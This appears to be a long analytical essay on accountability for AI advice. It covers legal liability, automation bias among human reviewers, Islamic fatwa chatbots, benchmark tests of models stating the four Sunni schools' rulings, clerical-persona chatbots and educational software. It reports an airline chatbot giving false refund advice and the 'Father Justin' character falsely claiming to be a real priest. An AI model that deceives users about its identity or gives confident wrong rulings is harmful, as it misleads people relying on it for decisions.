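| The new British articles | What the reviewer did in each case | She leaves each file open for a few minutes without reading it |
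| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's design and the overseers' training and authority | Trained overseers have too many cases |
| American exemption for clinical software | Whether a professional could review the basis | Nobody opens the explanation |
| California's insurance rule | Who refused the care and what they considered | A doctor confirms that she read a history she only skimmed |

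### When the advice turns out to be wrong

An adviser can be responsible for bad advice even when the person who follows it is making her own decision about her own affairs. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a clear example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to refund the difference because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

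British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described Air Canada as arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

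A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt's case was easy in some respects. The airline controlled the policy, the answer was plainly wrong, and the loss was a known sum. A payroll clerk who resigns after encouragement from a chatbot would find it much harder to prove that the advice was careless, or that she would otherwise have stayed. But under the tribunal's reasoning, a company that offers advice through software can't pass responsibility to the software, because software can't hold it.

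A doctor is in a harder position because she decides for someone else. In a malpractice claim, a court usually asks whether she acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the circumstances. She can be found negligent even if she followed a program's advice, and rejecting the advice is not negligent in itself. If she prescribes a suggested dose that the patient's chart plainly ruled out, the suggestion will be a weak defence. If her examination of a patient leads her to reject a warning that was correct, her notes of the examination may be her best evidence. They may not fully protect her, since jurors in experiments have tended to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice.

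Designing software so that a doctor can independently review its recommendations can add to her legal exposure. If the program displays its sources and reasoning, the vendor can argue that she had every opportunity to notice the mistake. That argument is fair if she had ten minutes and ignored an obvious contradiction. If the hospital gave her 30 seconds, the explanation mostly helps the vendor, and she is close to being a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

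### Records of who decided what, and why

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and why she agreed. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. The ICO had already warned reviewers, in a 2019 post summarised by Data Protection Report, that if they routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

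The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, if they control those logs. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal requires them to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum can be too short. In the Cigna case, seven months passed between Nick van Terheyden's blood test and an outside reviewer's finding that it was justified. Logs also record what the software did, and may contain nothing about the human reviewer's reasoning. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It suggests recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next.

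For a job applicant whom the software marked red, a useful record might read:

> The screening program (version 4.2) scored this application 31 out of 100 on 3 March, mainly because of a two-year gap in employment. Ms Okafor, recruitment manager, read the CV and all five answers before opening the score. She disregarded the gap, which the applicant explained as parental leave. She rejected the application because the job requires a forklift licence, which the applicant doesn't have. Ms Okafor could have invited the applicant to interview without further approval. Mr Lund handles appeals.

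The applicant can contest this by producing a forklift licence. An auditor can ask whether the job needs one, or whether Ms Okafor has waived the requirement for other people. A record that said only "score reviewed, decision confirmed" would give them little to contest or check.

Written reasons also have weaknesses. A reviewer can copy the same sentence into 200 files, and a language model can write a different plausible reason for each. The record is more convincing if the system saves the reviewer's first judgement before showing the score, because she can't adjust it to match. Requiring a specific one-sentence reason for every decision, not only for overrides, would take some time but would avoid penalising disagreement.

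### Liability for a badly designed review

Suppose Ms Okafor has one afternoon to review 400 applications, and she wrongly rejects someone after glancing at the software's red label. Her name is on the decision, although someone else chose the software and set her workload.

Data protection law mostly places responsibility on the employer, not on the employee who reviews the decision. The Dutch authority fined Uber as a company, and if a British employer's review fails the test of meaningful involvement, the employer must provide the safeguards. SCHUFA extends the law's reach to a supplier, but only in certain circumstances. In that case, the credit agency held OQ's data and calculated her score itself. A firm that sells software for a bank to run on the bank's own computers is in a different position, because the bank does the calculating.

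The AI Act comes closer to the people who design the review, since it gives duties to both the provider and the deployer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides these duties unevenly and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For Ms Okafor, the context is the afternoon deadline, which the software company didn't set and may not know about.

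People who want compensation have further options, but these are limited. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective diagnostic program could claim against its maker without proving negligence. The rules cover physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover a lost job or a refused loan, or harm caused by a hospital's staffing plan, which is not a product. A job applicant could try claiming for discrimination or unlawful use of her data, but she would need to find out how the employer had reached its decision.

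A hospital or insurer could in principle be liable in negligence for designing a review that had no real chance of catching errors. The claimant would have to show that a better review would probably have caught the error. The best evidence would be the organisation's own test with planted errors. A hospital that runs such a test and learns that its doctors catch only 30% of errors has created evidence against itself, while a hospital that never tests can say it didn't know. Green's proposal that agencies prove their oversight works before they adopt a system would remove that advantage, because an organisation without test results would not be allowed to use the software.

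## Religious guidance

Few of these laws cover religious advice. Illinois exempts religious counselling from its rules on AI therapy, and California's ban on implying that a chatbot holds a health care licence doesn't stop a company from naming one "Sheikh" or "Father". Religious communities have their own rules about who may answer a question. Under Islamic rules on fatwas, an answer's validity depends partly on who gives it, so a program could state Islamic law correctly and still not give a fatwa.

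### What a mufti adds

*Sacred or Synthetic* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a ruling, which is a school of law's established position, from a fatwa, which is more specific and takes context into account. For example, the schools have settled positions on which words end a marriage. But when a man who shouted at his wife during an argument wants to know whether they are still married, someone has to ask him exactly what he said, what he meant and whether he has said it before.

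*Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, from Egypt's state fatwa institution, Dar Al-Ifta, lists the main conditions for being a mufti. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, trustworthy, morally upright in public and in private, of sound mind, vigilant, and able to derive rulings. Most of these conditions concern character rather than legal skill. Nobody should rely on a person who lacks them, even if he is a *mujtahid*, a scholar capable of independent legal reasoning.

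The conditions are strict because the mufti speaks on someone else's behalf. Dar Al-Ifta quotes the medieval jurist al-Nawawi, who called the mufti an heir of the prophets and compared him to someone who signs in God's name. Al-Nawawi also accepted that muftis make mistakes. Atif and colleagues cite a saying of the Prophet that a jurist who errs after a sincere effort still earns a reward, and a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gained half of knowledge. A mufti therefore answers for his honesty and effort as well as for the result. A program could produce the same text, but it has no sincerity to judge and loses nothing if it is wrong.

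*AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay published by MUIS, the Islamic Religious Council of Singapore, reports a similar argument about intention. People who hear the call to prayer over a loudspeaker can assume that the person at the other end means it as worship, but they can't assume this about text from ChatGPT. A sceptic could reply that nobody can inspect the caller's intention either, and that listeners really trust the mosque that chose him. A mosque could also vouch for a chatbot's sources, but it would be vouching for a collection of texts, and nobody would have considered the case of the man who shouted at his wife.

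A mufti is accountable for the answer he gives, and the person who asked is accountable for what they do with it. If a chatbot answers instead, that person's responsibility stays the same, but it is much less clear who is accountable for the answer.

### Dar Al-Ifta's case against AI fatwas

Dar Al-Ifta wrote its fatwa for someone who often asked AI applications about religious rulings. The fatwa first states that AI is permissible in principle and that using it for a lawful purpose is lawful, because means take the same ruling as the ends they serve. It then gives several reasons why relying on AI for a fatwa is impermissible.

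One reason is that the answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, whereas a fatwa is meant to make an unclear matter clear. Dar Al-Ifta also objects that the applications follow no sound method for deriving rulings, can't identify authoritative sources, and can't assess either the facts they receive or the conclusions they draw.

Dar Al-Ifta also argues that some rulings depend on custom and people's interests, which change with time and place. It quotes the jurist al-Qarafi, who wrote that applying a custom-based ruling after the custom has changed goes against scholarly consensus and shows ignorance of the religion. Suppose the law requires a husband to support his wife at the level customary for people like them. A program that copied the amounts from a twelfth-century book would give the couple a useless answer, even though it quoted the book accurately.

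Some of these objections are stronger than others. Errors alone can't disqualify software, since muftis make them too. Developers can also fix some of the problems, for example by limiting a program to approved sources and making it ask where the user lives. The ruling partly depends on the state of the technology, since it says "no current applications" match the flexibility of a qualified human. But even a future application that did would not meet the conditions for a mufti, because software can't be an accountable Muslim of good character.

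The prohibition covers only relying on AI to obtain a fatwa. Someone who uses an AI search tool to find a fatwa that Dar Al-Ifta has already published is relying on the muftis who wrote it, provided that he reads the fatwa and not just the tool's summary.

### Nahdlatul Ulama on asking and acting

Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) and Muhammadiyah are the two largest Islamic organisations in Indonesia. NU's scholars discussed AI at a national meeting in Jakarta on 18–20 September 2023, but news reports differ on what they decided.

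Adeni's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Source of Islamic Information* translates the account on NU's website, which says the meeting "determined that it is permissible to ask AI about religion", but that treating the answers as a guide to practice is *haram*, or forbidden. Antara, the Indonesian news agency, reported the same position from a press conference by Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission that dealt with the question. Another Antara article, *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, repeats it. However, the news site Okezone, which also cites NU's website, reports that even asking AI about religious matters is not allowed, because nobody can vouch for the answers and they vary from one time to the next.

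The version that permits asking has better support, since it comes from both the commission's chairman and the website. "Asking" may also mean different things in the reports. Hasan said that people can't yet request a fatwa from AI. A Muslim might therefore be free to ask ChatGPT what fasting involves, but not for a ruling on whether he must make up the days he missed through illness.

A rule that lets people ask a chatbot but forbids them to act on its answer is hard to follow. Someone who asks at sunset how to combine two prayers while travelling probably wants to pray in the next few minutes. The rule depends on him taking the answer to a scholar first, but the chatbot doesn't arrange this. In the British trial of personal advice, most participants said they had followed the advice. Religious users may be more careful, but they have to remember the prohibition while reading a fluent answer,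 much as they would have to remember a disclaimer.

Besides the risk of false answers, Hasan objected that non-Muslims currently develop AI, which he thought biased its answers. The meeting recommended that NU build its own AI system, with content from people who have the authority to give fatwas. Okezone reports that helping to improve such systems can be a collective duty, meaning one that the community must make sure somebody fulfils. Control over the content would address only the complaint about bias. A model can still misstate an approved text, and the meeting's decision, as reported, doesn't settle whether Muslims could act on the answers of an NU system.

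### Muhammadiyah's ChatHPT

Muhammadiyah was more welcoming from the start. Adeni quotes a 2023 article on its website that advised people to use AI as a tutor, not as a "jockey", Indonesian slang for someone who sits an exam in your place. Muhammadiyah has since launched a chatbot at its national conference on religious rulings, held in Surabaya. *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*, a report in Singapore's Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian, describes how the chatbot works.

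HPT stands for *Himpunan Putusan Tarjih*, the collected rulings that Muhammadiyah's scholars have reached jointly from the Quran and the Prophet's example. These rulings were available in books and digital documents, but finding one could mean searching thousands of pages. Users ask ChatHPT questions in everyday language. The program searches for relevant documents and writes an answer with references to the original texts, which the user can check.

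When asked about its function, ChatHPT describes itself as a "research assistant" that doesn't draw on general knowledge of Islam or on other schools of law, except where a Muhammadiyah fatwa mentions them. Its database has three parts:

| Material | Pages |
|---|---|
| Rulings and fatwas | 928 |
| Principles of Islamic legal reasoning | 1,222 |
| People, institutions and terms | 2,302 |

Rulings and fatwas make up only about a fifth of the 4,452 pages. The program could find plenty of material on legal principles even for a question that Muhammadiyah's scholars have never considered. If it used those principles to work out an answer, it would be doing a mufti's job rather than a research assistant's. The program's self-description doesn't rule this out, because a language model's account of how it works is not evidence that it works that way. A tester could check by asking questions on which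 no ruling exists and counting how often the program reports that there is none.

Smoking is one of the five most common topics. Muhammadiyah declared it forbidden in March 2010, and its fatwa requires smokers to do everything they can to stop. ChatHPT can find and link to the fatwa. But a man who has tried to quit three times may want to know whether he has done enough, and the text doesn't settle that. A scholar who knew him could take his efforts into account and might also send him to a doctor.

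Muhammadiyah's chairman, Haedar Nashir, welcomed the chatbot but warned that people must not treat its answers as official fatwas. He said that the power to decide and to issue fatwas remains with the organisation's council and national conference. His warning is more useful than a general one about mistakes because he specified who decides. But few of the chatbot's users will see a remark to the press, and those who ask only about prayer won't see the "research assistant" description if it appears only when someone asks about the chatbot itself. The warning would do more good next to each answer.

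The links partly make up for this, because they can lead to official fatwas even though the answer itself is not one. But they protect only the users who open them, and people in the question-answering study that Warren and colleagues describe usually didn't.

ChatHPT received about 13,000 questions in its three-month trial, and the number jumped to 50,756 within a day of the launch. Questions about prayer and other religious practices were the largest group, at 16.2%, about three times the share of the next topic. Many of these were about matters such as the number of cycles in a prayer, which a fixed set of rulings can settle. Other common topics were marriage and divorce, trade and interest, and online transactions, where the answer often depends on facts that the user may leave out. The figures show strong demand, but not how many people acted on an answer or asked a scholar afterwards.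 Muhammadiyah could learn more by asking users what they did next and having its scholars check a sample of the answers.

### Connecting the questioner to a cleric

In *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, Ahmad (2026) surveys other ways of handling such questions. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, a chat service that answered a fixed set of common questions. The department and the UAE Fatwa Council have since added automated fatwas to services that also run through a website, an app, WhatsApp and text messages. Ahmad says the council's chatbot draws on a fixed, authoritative body of material.

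A system that returns answers scholars have approved in advance is less flexible than a language model, but it is clearer who is responsible for the answers. If the answer on fasting while pregnant is wrong, the council that wrote or approved it can correct it for everyone. The program matches each question to an answer, and it can choose the wrong one. For example, a woman who is breastfeeding might receive the answer about pregnancy, which may not apply to her.

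Saudi authorities have placed mobile robots in the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca to give pilgrims guidance in several languages. One of them, Manara, can also connect pilgrims to a scholar by video, which Ahmad calls a hybrid of automation and oversight by clerics. The scholar can ask what happened, notice that the pilgrim has misunderstood the question, and take responsibility for the answer. ChatHPT users have to find a qualified person themselves.

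How well this works depends on when the robot offers the call. A pilgrim who made a mistake in one of the rites may have to repeat the rite or make up for the mistake, and he may not realise that his case is unusual. If the robot gives him a confident general answer first, he has little reason to ask for a scholar. It would be safer to offer the call automatically for certain kinds of question, much as clinicians set the emergency rules for the maternal health service in India. Scholars would also need to be available in enough languages and at busy times, or the pilgrim would have to choose between a long wait and the robot's answer.

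Religious institutions can also make scholars easier to reach without software. In 2017, Al-Azhar, the Egyptian centre of Islamic learning, tried out fatwa kiosks in Cairo with staff who answered questions on the spot. Everyone who uses a kiosk talks to a person, though a kiosk helps fewer people than a chatbot can.

### How well models state the four schools' rulings

Most general-purpose chatbots have no approved body of rulings, so their users depend on what the model learned in training. Atif and colleagues tested this knowledge with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, purity, charity, pilgrimage, marriage and divorce. Each question appears in Arabic and English and has an answer for each of the four main schools of Sunni law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The answers come from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law.

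The researchers asked six models for the position of a named school and graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

| Model | Fully correct, English | Wrong, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Wrong, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
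| Allam | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 39% | 7% | 47% |

Every model gave fully correct answers less than half the time. Although the encyclopedia is in Arabic, all of them did worse in Arabic, including Fanar and Allam, which their developers built for Arabic and English.

For the three best models, though, the lower scores in Arabic mostly reflect answers going from fully to partly correct. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers dropped by 18 percentage points, while its share of wrong ones rose by only two. A partly correct answer may contain a real mistake, but an answer could also be graded partly correct for adding relevant information that nobody had asked for. The lower scores may therefore overstate how much more often these models mislead people in Arabic. This caveat applies less to Gemma, whose share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 58%.

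GPT-4o was one of the models tested, but it also turned the encyclopedia's text into questions and answers, translated them into English and graded all the answers. People checked the questions and translations, and two annotators per language graded a sample of the answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o was acceptable in English, but in Arabic it barely reached the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. GPT-4o's role in creating and grading the test could easily explain its narrow lead over Gemini in English.

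In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of the Hanafi answers and 37% of the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that more Hanafi material is available online. Another possible reason appears in the study's limitations. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries in which they noticed mistakes, so the reference answers for the other schools may contain more uncorrected errors.

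The researchers then checked whether the three best models would admit ignorance, using a tenth of the questions, or 48 in each language. The instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong. In English, it declined only 20%. GPT-4o declined nothing in English and got about 45% wrong. (This test seems to have counted every answer as either right or wrong, so these error rates aren't comparable with those in the table.)

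A stricter version of the warning added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake. GPT-4o then declined 38% of the Arabic questions and answered 30% wrongly, so nearly half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic. In English it declined only 4%, down from 25% under the milder warning.

These shifts are too large to be explained by gaps in the models' knowledge. Gemini declined more than four times as often in Arabic as in English, but it wasn't four or five times as likely to be wrong. How often it declined seems to have depended more on the language of the conversation than on the difficulty of the question. An Arabic speaker would have received very few false rulings from it but also very few answers, while an English speaker asking the same questions would have received many right answers and many wrong ones.

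The tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini date from 2024 and early 2025, and the current models are several generations newer, so the scores probably understate what a current model can do. *Evaluating AI-Generated Fatwas* (Billah, 2023) is also dated. It compared answers from ChatGPT and Google Bard with official fatwas from NU and Muhammadiyah, and concluded that AI couldn't reason as a mufti does. But its main reason for not recommending AI as a source of fatwas was that nobody could answer for their credibility and authority, and a better score wouldn't change that. Even a perfect score on FiqhQA would show only that a model can report the schools' rulings, because the test deliberately leaves out fatwas.

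### Four positions on one funeral prayer

One of the FiqhQA questions is whether Muslims should perform the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Suppose a man in Manchester learns that his grandmother has died in Lahore. He can't get there in time, so he asks a chatbot whether he may pray for her at home.

The Prophet performed this prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. The Maliki and Hanafi schools treat this as a special privilege of the Prophet's, so they don't prescribe the prayer for anyone else. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it, because two authentic reports establish it and anyone who claims it was a special privilege needs evidence.

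A chatbot that lists all four positions answers the man truthfully. Ahmad recommends this approach because Islamic scholarship treats disagreement within reasonable bounds as normal and often productive. He worries that a single fluent answer makes one opinion look like the consensus and hides the others. By this standard, listing the positions respects the man's freedom more than a plain yes or no would.

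But two schools support the prayer and two don't, and he isn't trained to judge whether the event was a special privilege, so he may choose the answer he was hoping for. Jurists have long objected to this, particularly when someone collects the most convenient opinion from each school. If he takes one school's lenient view on fasting, another's on prayer and a third's on divorce, he could end up with a set of practices that no school would accept, following his own preferences instead of the law he meant to follow.

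The problem is that only the questioner's wishes decide between the opinions. Leniency isn't the objection, since a mufti may recommend a lenient view to somebody in difficulty, and the answer this questioner hopes for would require him to do more. Traditionally, many jurists held that a layperson has no school of his own and follows the school of the mufti he asks. He still chooses, but he chooses a person he trusts, before he knows the answer. With a list of four opinions, he sees the answers before he chooses.

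ChatHPT gives only Muhammadiyah's interpretation, which is clear guidance for someone who already accepts Muhammadiyah's authority. But Berita Harian reports that many users first encounter the organisation's approach through the chatbot. These users could easily mistake one organisation's view for the view of Islam as a whole.

A better program would first ask the man which school or mosque he follows. If his family is Hanafi, as many in Pakistan are, it could explain that his school doesn't prescribe this prayer, mention that two others do, and suggest that he ask his imam what he can do for his grandmother instead. The imam might suggest prayers for her that all four schools accept. If the man doesn't follow any school, the program can explain the disagreement and help him find someone to ask. It shouldn't choose between the schools for him or leave him thinking he has to settle the legal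 question himself before the funeral.

### Chatbots with clerical titles

Some chatbots are presented as having a religious standing that they lack. Ahmad's survey lists SheikhGPT as a virtual scholar that gives rulings and explanations but discloses very little about its sources. A notice that its answers are not fatwas would conflict with its name, which implies that the user is consulting a scholar. Users may see the notice only once, but they see the name whenever they open the program.

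The clearest example is Father Justin, an animated chatbot released in April 2024 by Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching. The character wore a priest's collar and told users that he was a real priest. After complaints, Catholic Answers removed the title and the collar within days and presented him as Justin, a lay theologian.

The change from priest to lay theologian mattered, even though the software could explain Church teaching just as well under either name. Catholics believe that a priest can do things that a lay theologian can't, such as forgive sins in confession, so a user who confessed to Father Justin could have left thinking that he had received absolution. Catholic Answers explained that it had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority. Adding a disclaimer instead would have meant asking users to disregard the impression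 that the character was designed to give.

A setting can have the same effect as a title. In 2024, visitors to St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne could enter a confessional and talk to an AI avatar of Jesus on a screen, in an experiment called *Deus in Machina*. The organisers made clear that it did not offer confession, but visitors sat where people normally confess. About two-thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. People can be moved by a painting without being deceived by it, so this doesn't mean that visitors mistook the avatar for Jesus. Unlike a painting, however, the avatar could give advice. A believer may disagree with a priest's advice about whether to forgive her brother, but she would find it much harder to reject the same advice from a figure with the face of Jesus.

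Magisterium AI searches Catholic documents and answers with citations, much as ChatHPT does with Muhammadiyah's rulings. A student might ask it what the Church teaches about fertility treatment. A couple with a clinic appointment on Tuesday might ask almost the same question, but they would take the answer as advice on whether to go. The program can state and cite the teaching in both cases, but it should detect that the couple are making a decision and suggest that they also talk to a priest they know. Catholic teaching leaves the final judgement to their own consciences, which they have a duty to inform. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, holds that only a human being is a moral agent who can bear responsibility for a decision.

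Researchers also give models clerical roles. In the FiqhQA tests of whether models would admit ignorance, the instructions began by telling the model it was an Islamic scholar. This is a common way to get better answers, but it means the model has to imitate an expert and also admit when it can't answer. Atif and colleagues didn't run the same test without the role, so their results don't show whether it made the models less willing to decline.

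### Access, privacy and help for scholars

Religious chatbots meet a need. Ahmad notes that they can lower barriers of language, money and institutional access. A convert in a small town who needs to know tonight how to wash before prayer may have no scholar nearby, or none who speaks her language. A chatbot that cites a reliable text is much better than a guess. Earlier technologies brought similar benefits and complaints. Critics accused preachers on cassette tapes of valuing emotion over precision, and people joked about "Sheikh Google" when fatwas became searchable online. But a tape or a website reproduced what a particular person had said, while a language model can produce a ruling that no scholar has ever given.

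Privacy matters too. Berita Harian introduces ChatHPT as a service for Muslims who have questions but are reluctant to ask a scholar. Someone who is ashamed of drinking, or afraid that her husband's family will hear that she asked about divorce, may tell a chatbot what she wouldn't tell the local imam. If she would otherwise ask no one, the chatbot may be her first step towards help. But the right advice for her depends especially on her circumstances, and if she is in danger at home, a correct summary of divorce law isn't enough. The chatbot should tell her how to reach a scholar who doesn't know her family and a service that can protect her.

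Her privacy is also limited. Users sign in to ChatHPT with a Muhammadiyah account, so the organisation's records may still link her to a question she hides from her imam. Berita Harian adds that the service is an opportunity to encourage users to join Muhammadiyah. There is nothing wrong with a religious organisation seeking members, but it should tell users who can read their questions and how long it keeps them.

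The least controversial use of AI is to help scholars. Akmal, in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa*, argues that AI is a legitimate tool for finding evidence, processing data and mapping scholars' opinions, as long as the mufti makes the final decision. Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa*, reach a similar conclusion about Malaysia, where state mufti departments issue most fatwas and a national body coordinates them. Scholars there deliberate together over the texts, the aims of Islamic law and the circumstances. AI could search several schools of law at once, find earlier cases that resemble a new one and identify contradictory fatwas. Malaysian institutions have barely begun to use it this way, and most of their work on AI is answering the public's questions about technology.

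This arrangement suits the software because its user can recognise a bad answer. Meerangani and colleagues list what a mufti would have to supply, including knowledge of local custom and a sense of the public interest. They also think AI can't tell definitive evidence from evidence that supports only a probable conclusion. They base the mufti's duty to check on *tabayyun*, the Quranic principle of verifying a report before acting on it.

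A mufti can be prone to automation bias like any other expert. If the program finds 20 earlier fatwas and misses the one that takes the opposite view, nothing on his screen will make him suspicious. If it also drafts the ruling and he has 60 questions to answer that day, he may approve drafts after a glance, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with refusals. The questioner would receive a fatwa with a qualified scholar's name on it and could not tell that he had hardly considered her case. A fatwa council could reduce this risk by having the mufti write down his first view before opening the draft, and by occasionally giving him a draft that leaves out an important opinion to see whether he notices.

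## Tutoring, course choice and grading

Schools decide many things for pupils who are too young to decide for themselves, or who don't yet know a subject well enough to see what they are missing. A 13-year-old can't change maths teachers or skip fractions, whereas someone who doubts a mufti's answer can ask another scholar. So when a school uses an advisory system, the learner may read the advice while a teacher answers for the result.

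| Decision | Who makes it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| What a learner studies next | The learner, from what the school allows | The teacher who sets those limits |
| How to respond to a learner's mistake | The tutor | The tutor, and whoever sets the tutor's workload |
| A grade, a place on a course or extra support | A teacher or another official of the institution | The same person, who owes the learner reasons |

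One program can influence tutoring, course choice and grading. Suppose a maths program gives a boy easy tasks for two months because he started badly. His tutor sees only those tasks, and at the end of term his teacher puts him in a lower set because he has never solved a hard one. To decide fairly, the teacher has to know that the program never gave him a hard task.

### Sharing the choice of the next task

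Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2008), in *Selecting Learning Tasks*, tested shared control, in which a program picks out a few suitable tasks and the learner chooses one. This is a compromise between having the program choose every task and letting the learner choose from everything in its database.

Their subject was dietetics. The tasks had five levels of difficulty and five levels of help, from a worked example with the reasoning explained to a problem with no help at all. After each task, the program scored the learner's competence, using quiz questions and a record of how she had used a simulator. She also rated the effort the task had taken, from 1 to 7. With competence converted to a similar scale, the program calculated

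reduction in help = competence − effort

Suppose Sanne, a health sciences student, has just studied a worked example at difficulty level 4, which compares three treatments for obesity. It gave the full solution without the reasoning, the second-highest level of help. Her competence score is 5 and her effort rating is 2, so her next task should give three levels less help, which means none. The database holds four candidates:

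| Task | Difficulty | Help | Does Sanne see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare treatments for a retired man who gardens | 4 | None | Yes |
| Compare treatments for a young office worker | 4 | None | Yes |
| Compare treatments for a taxi driver | 4 | Full solution | No, because she no longer needs it |
| Work out how smoking affects a woman's weight | 5 | None | No, because she hasn't solved a level 4 task unaided |

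She picks the gardener because he reminds her of her grandfather. Both tasks need the same method, so she can't choose badly. She also can't ask for something harder. The experiment used the same procedure but offered three tasks.

Extra rules deal with misleading scores. For example, the program never reduces help for anyone with a competence score of 3 or lower. Without this rule, if Sanne had scored 3 and reported an effort of 1, the formula would have taken away two levels of help. The rule is sensible because a task can feel easy to someone who has misunderstood it.

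The experiment had 55 students. Some received tasks adapted to their own scores, and the others received the sequence the program had worked out for another student. In both groups, the program made the final choice of task for some students, and the others chose for themselves. Sharing control by giving students the final choice raised the effort they said they put into learning from 4.07 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on their test scores or their interest in the tasks. Adapting the tasks raised the average test score from about 12.0 to 13.6 out of 17, after adjustment for the extra time those students spent.

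Corbalan and colleagues also report greater "task involvement" under shared control. But that measure combines test scores with self-reported effort, so it adds little to the finding about effort.

The choice may have been too trivial to matter. In *Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (2009), the same three researchers gave 94 students problems about inheritance. Some students with shared control chose among tasks much like their last one, while others chose among tasks with a new species and a new trait. On a later test of unfamiliar problems, the students with varied choices scored 7.0 out of 12, compared with 5.3 for those with similar choices, but they did no better than students whose program had chosen everything. Students with shared control were also less confident, at 4.49 out of 7 compared with 4.98 under system control. The two experiments provide modest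 evidence that shared control improves motivation, but no good evidence that it teaches people more than system control does.

The case against letting novices choose entirely alone is stronger. In the research that Corbalan and colleagues review, novices often choose what they like over what they need and skip essential material. In one study, nursing students learning statistics tended to choose medical examples, and education students chose educational ones. Familiar examples make the work feel relevant, but a student who has only averaged blood pressures may not recognise the same problem in a budget. Secondary school pupils rarely consider how difficult a task is, or how much help it offers, when they choose one.

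Two older studies cited in the 2008 paper are less direct evidence than they look. In both, learners with little prior knowledge learned less under learner control than those who knew more. That would probably happen whether or not learners had control, so the better comparison is between novices who choose for themselves and novices who don't.

### Age and the teacher's duty

A teacher can give pupils more choice as they get older and more competent. An eight-year-old might choose which animals appear in a division problem, a 13-year-old the order of three topics, and a 16-year-old whether to continue with maths at all. An adult at an evening class can skip any lesson, and the program only needs to warn her which later lessons depend on it. She is entitled to make her own choices, even if they are as bad as a child's would be. But a teacher has a duty to see that a child learns to read,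 even if the child would never pick a reading task.

That duty also limits the teacher. She can refuse to let a pupil avoid fractions, but she should be able to tell him why he needs them, and "the program chose it" isn't a reason. Pupils also need a way around the program's limits. If Sanne thinks she is ready for the smoking task, she should be able to ask her teacher to let her try it. She would lose only half an hour if she failed, but could be held back all year if the program wrongly rated her as a beginner.

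### Choosing a course

A poor choice of course can set a student back years. Degree Compass, which Austin Peay State University in Tennessee introduced in 2011, compares a student's record with those of past students. It ranks courses by how far they would move her toward her degree and how well she is likely to do in them, and displays the result as a star rating.

Star ratings for courses are easy to read, but they combine reasons that call for different responses. If statistics gets two stars because a student's degree doesn't require it, she can ignore it. If it gets two stars because students with similar records have struggled, she may still need the course and should look for extra help. A rating based on past grades could also steer students away from difficult subjects they could manage with support.

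A better platform would show each reason separately. For the student whose school software ranked pharmacy first although she had never studied chemistry, the platform could show pharmacy with the missing requirement beside it, a pharmacy degree with a foundation year that teaches chemistry, and a public health degree she could enter now. She would then see that her choice is partly between an extra year of study and a different career.

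A human adviser can still ask a student why she wants to be a pharmacist, and may learn that her parents own a pharmacy and she would rather do research. He can phone a department to ask whether it makes exceptions. If she has a low predicted grade, he can explain that it describes people with similar records and ask what went wrong in her last maths course. He is also accountable for the guidance, which is difficult if he sees only the program's star ratings, so he needs to see the reasons she is given and the courses the program left out.

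### How study modes hold back answers

A chatbot can solve most school maths problems in seconds, so pupils can copy the solution without doing any maths. ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Khan Academy's Khanmigo are meant to prevent this by asking questions or giving hints before giving an answer.

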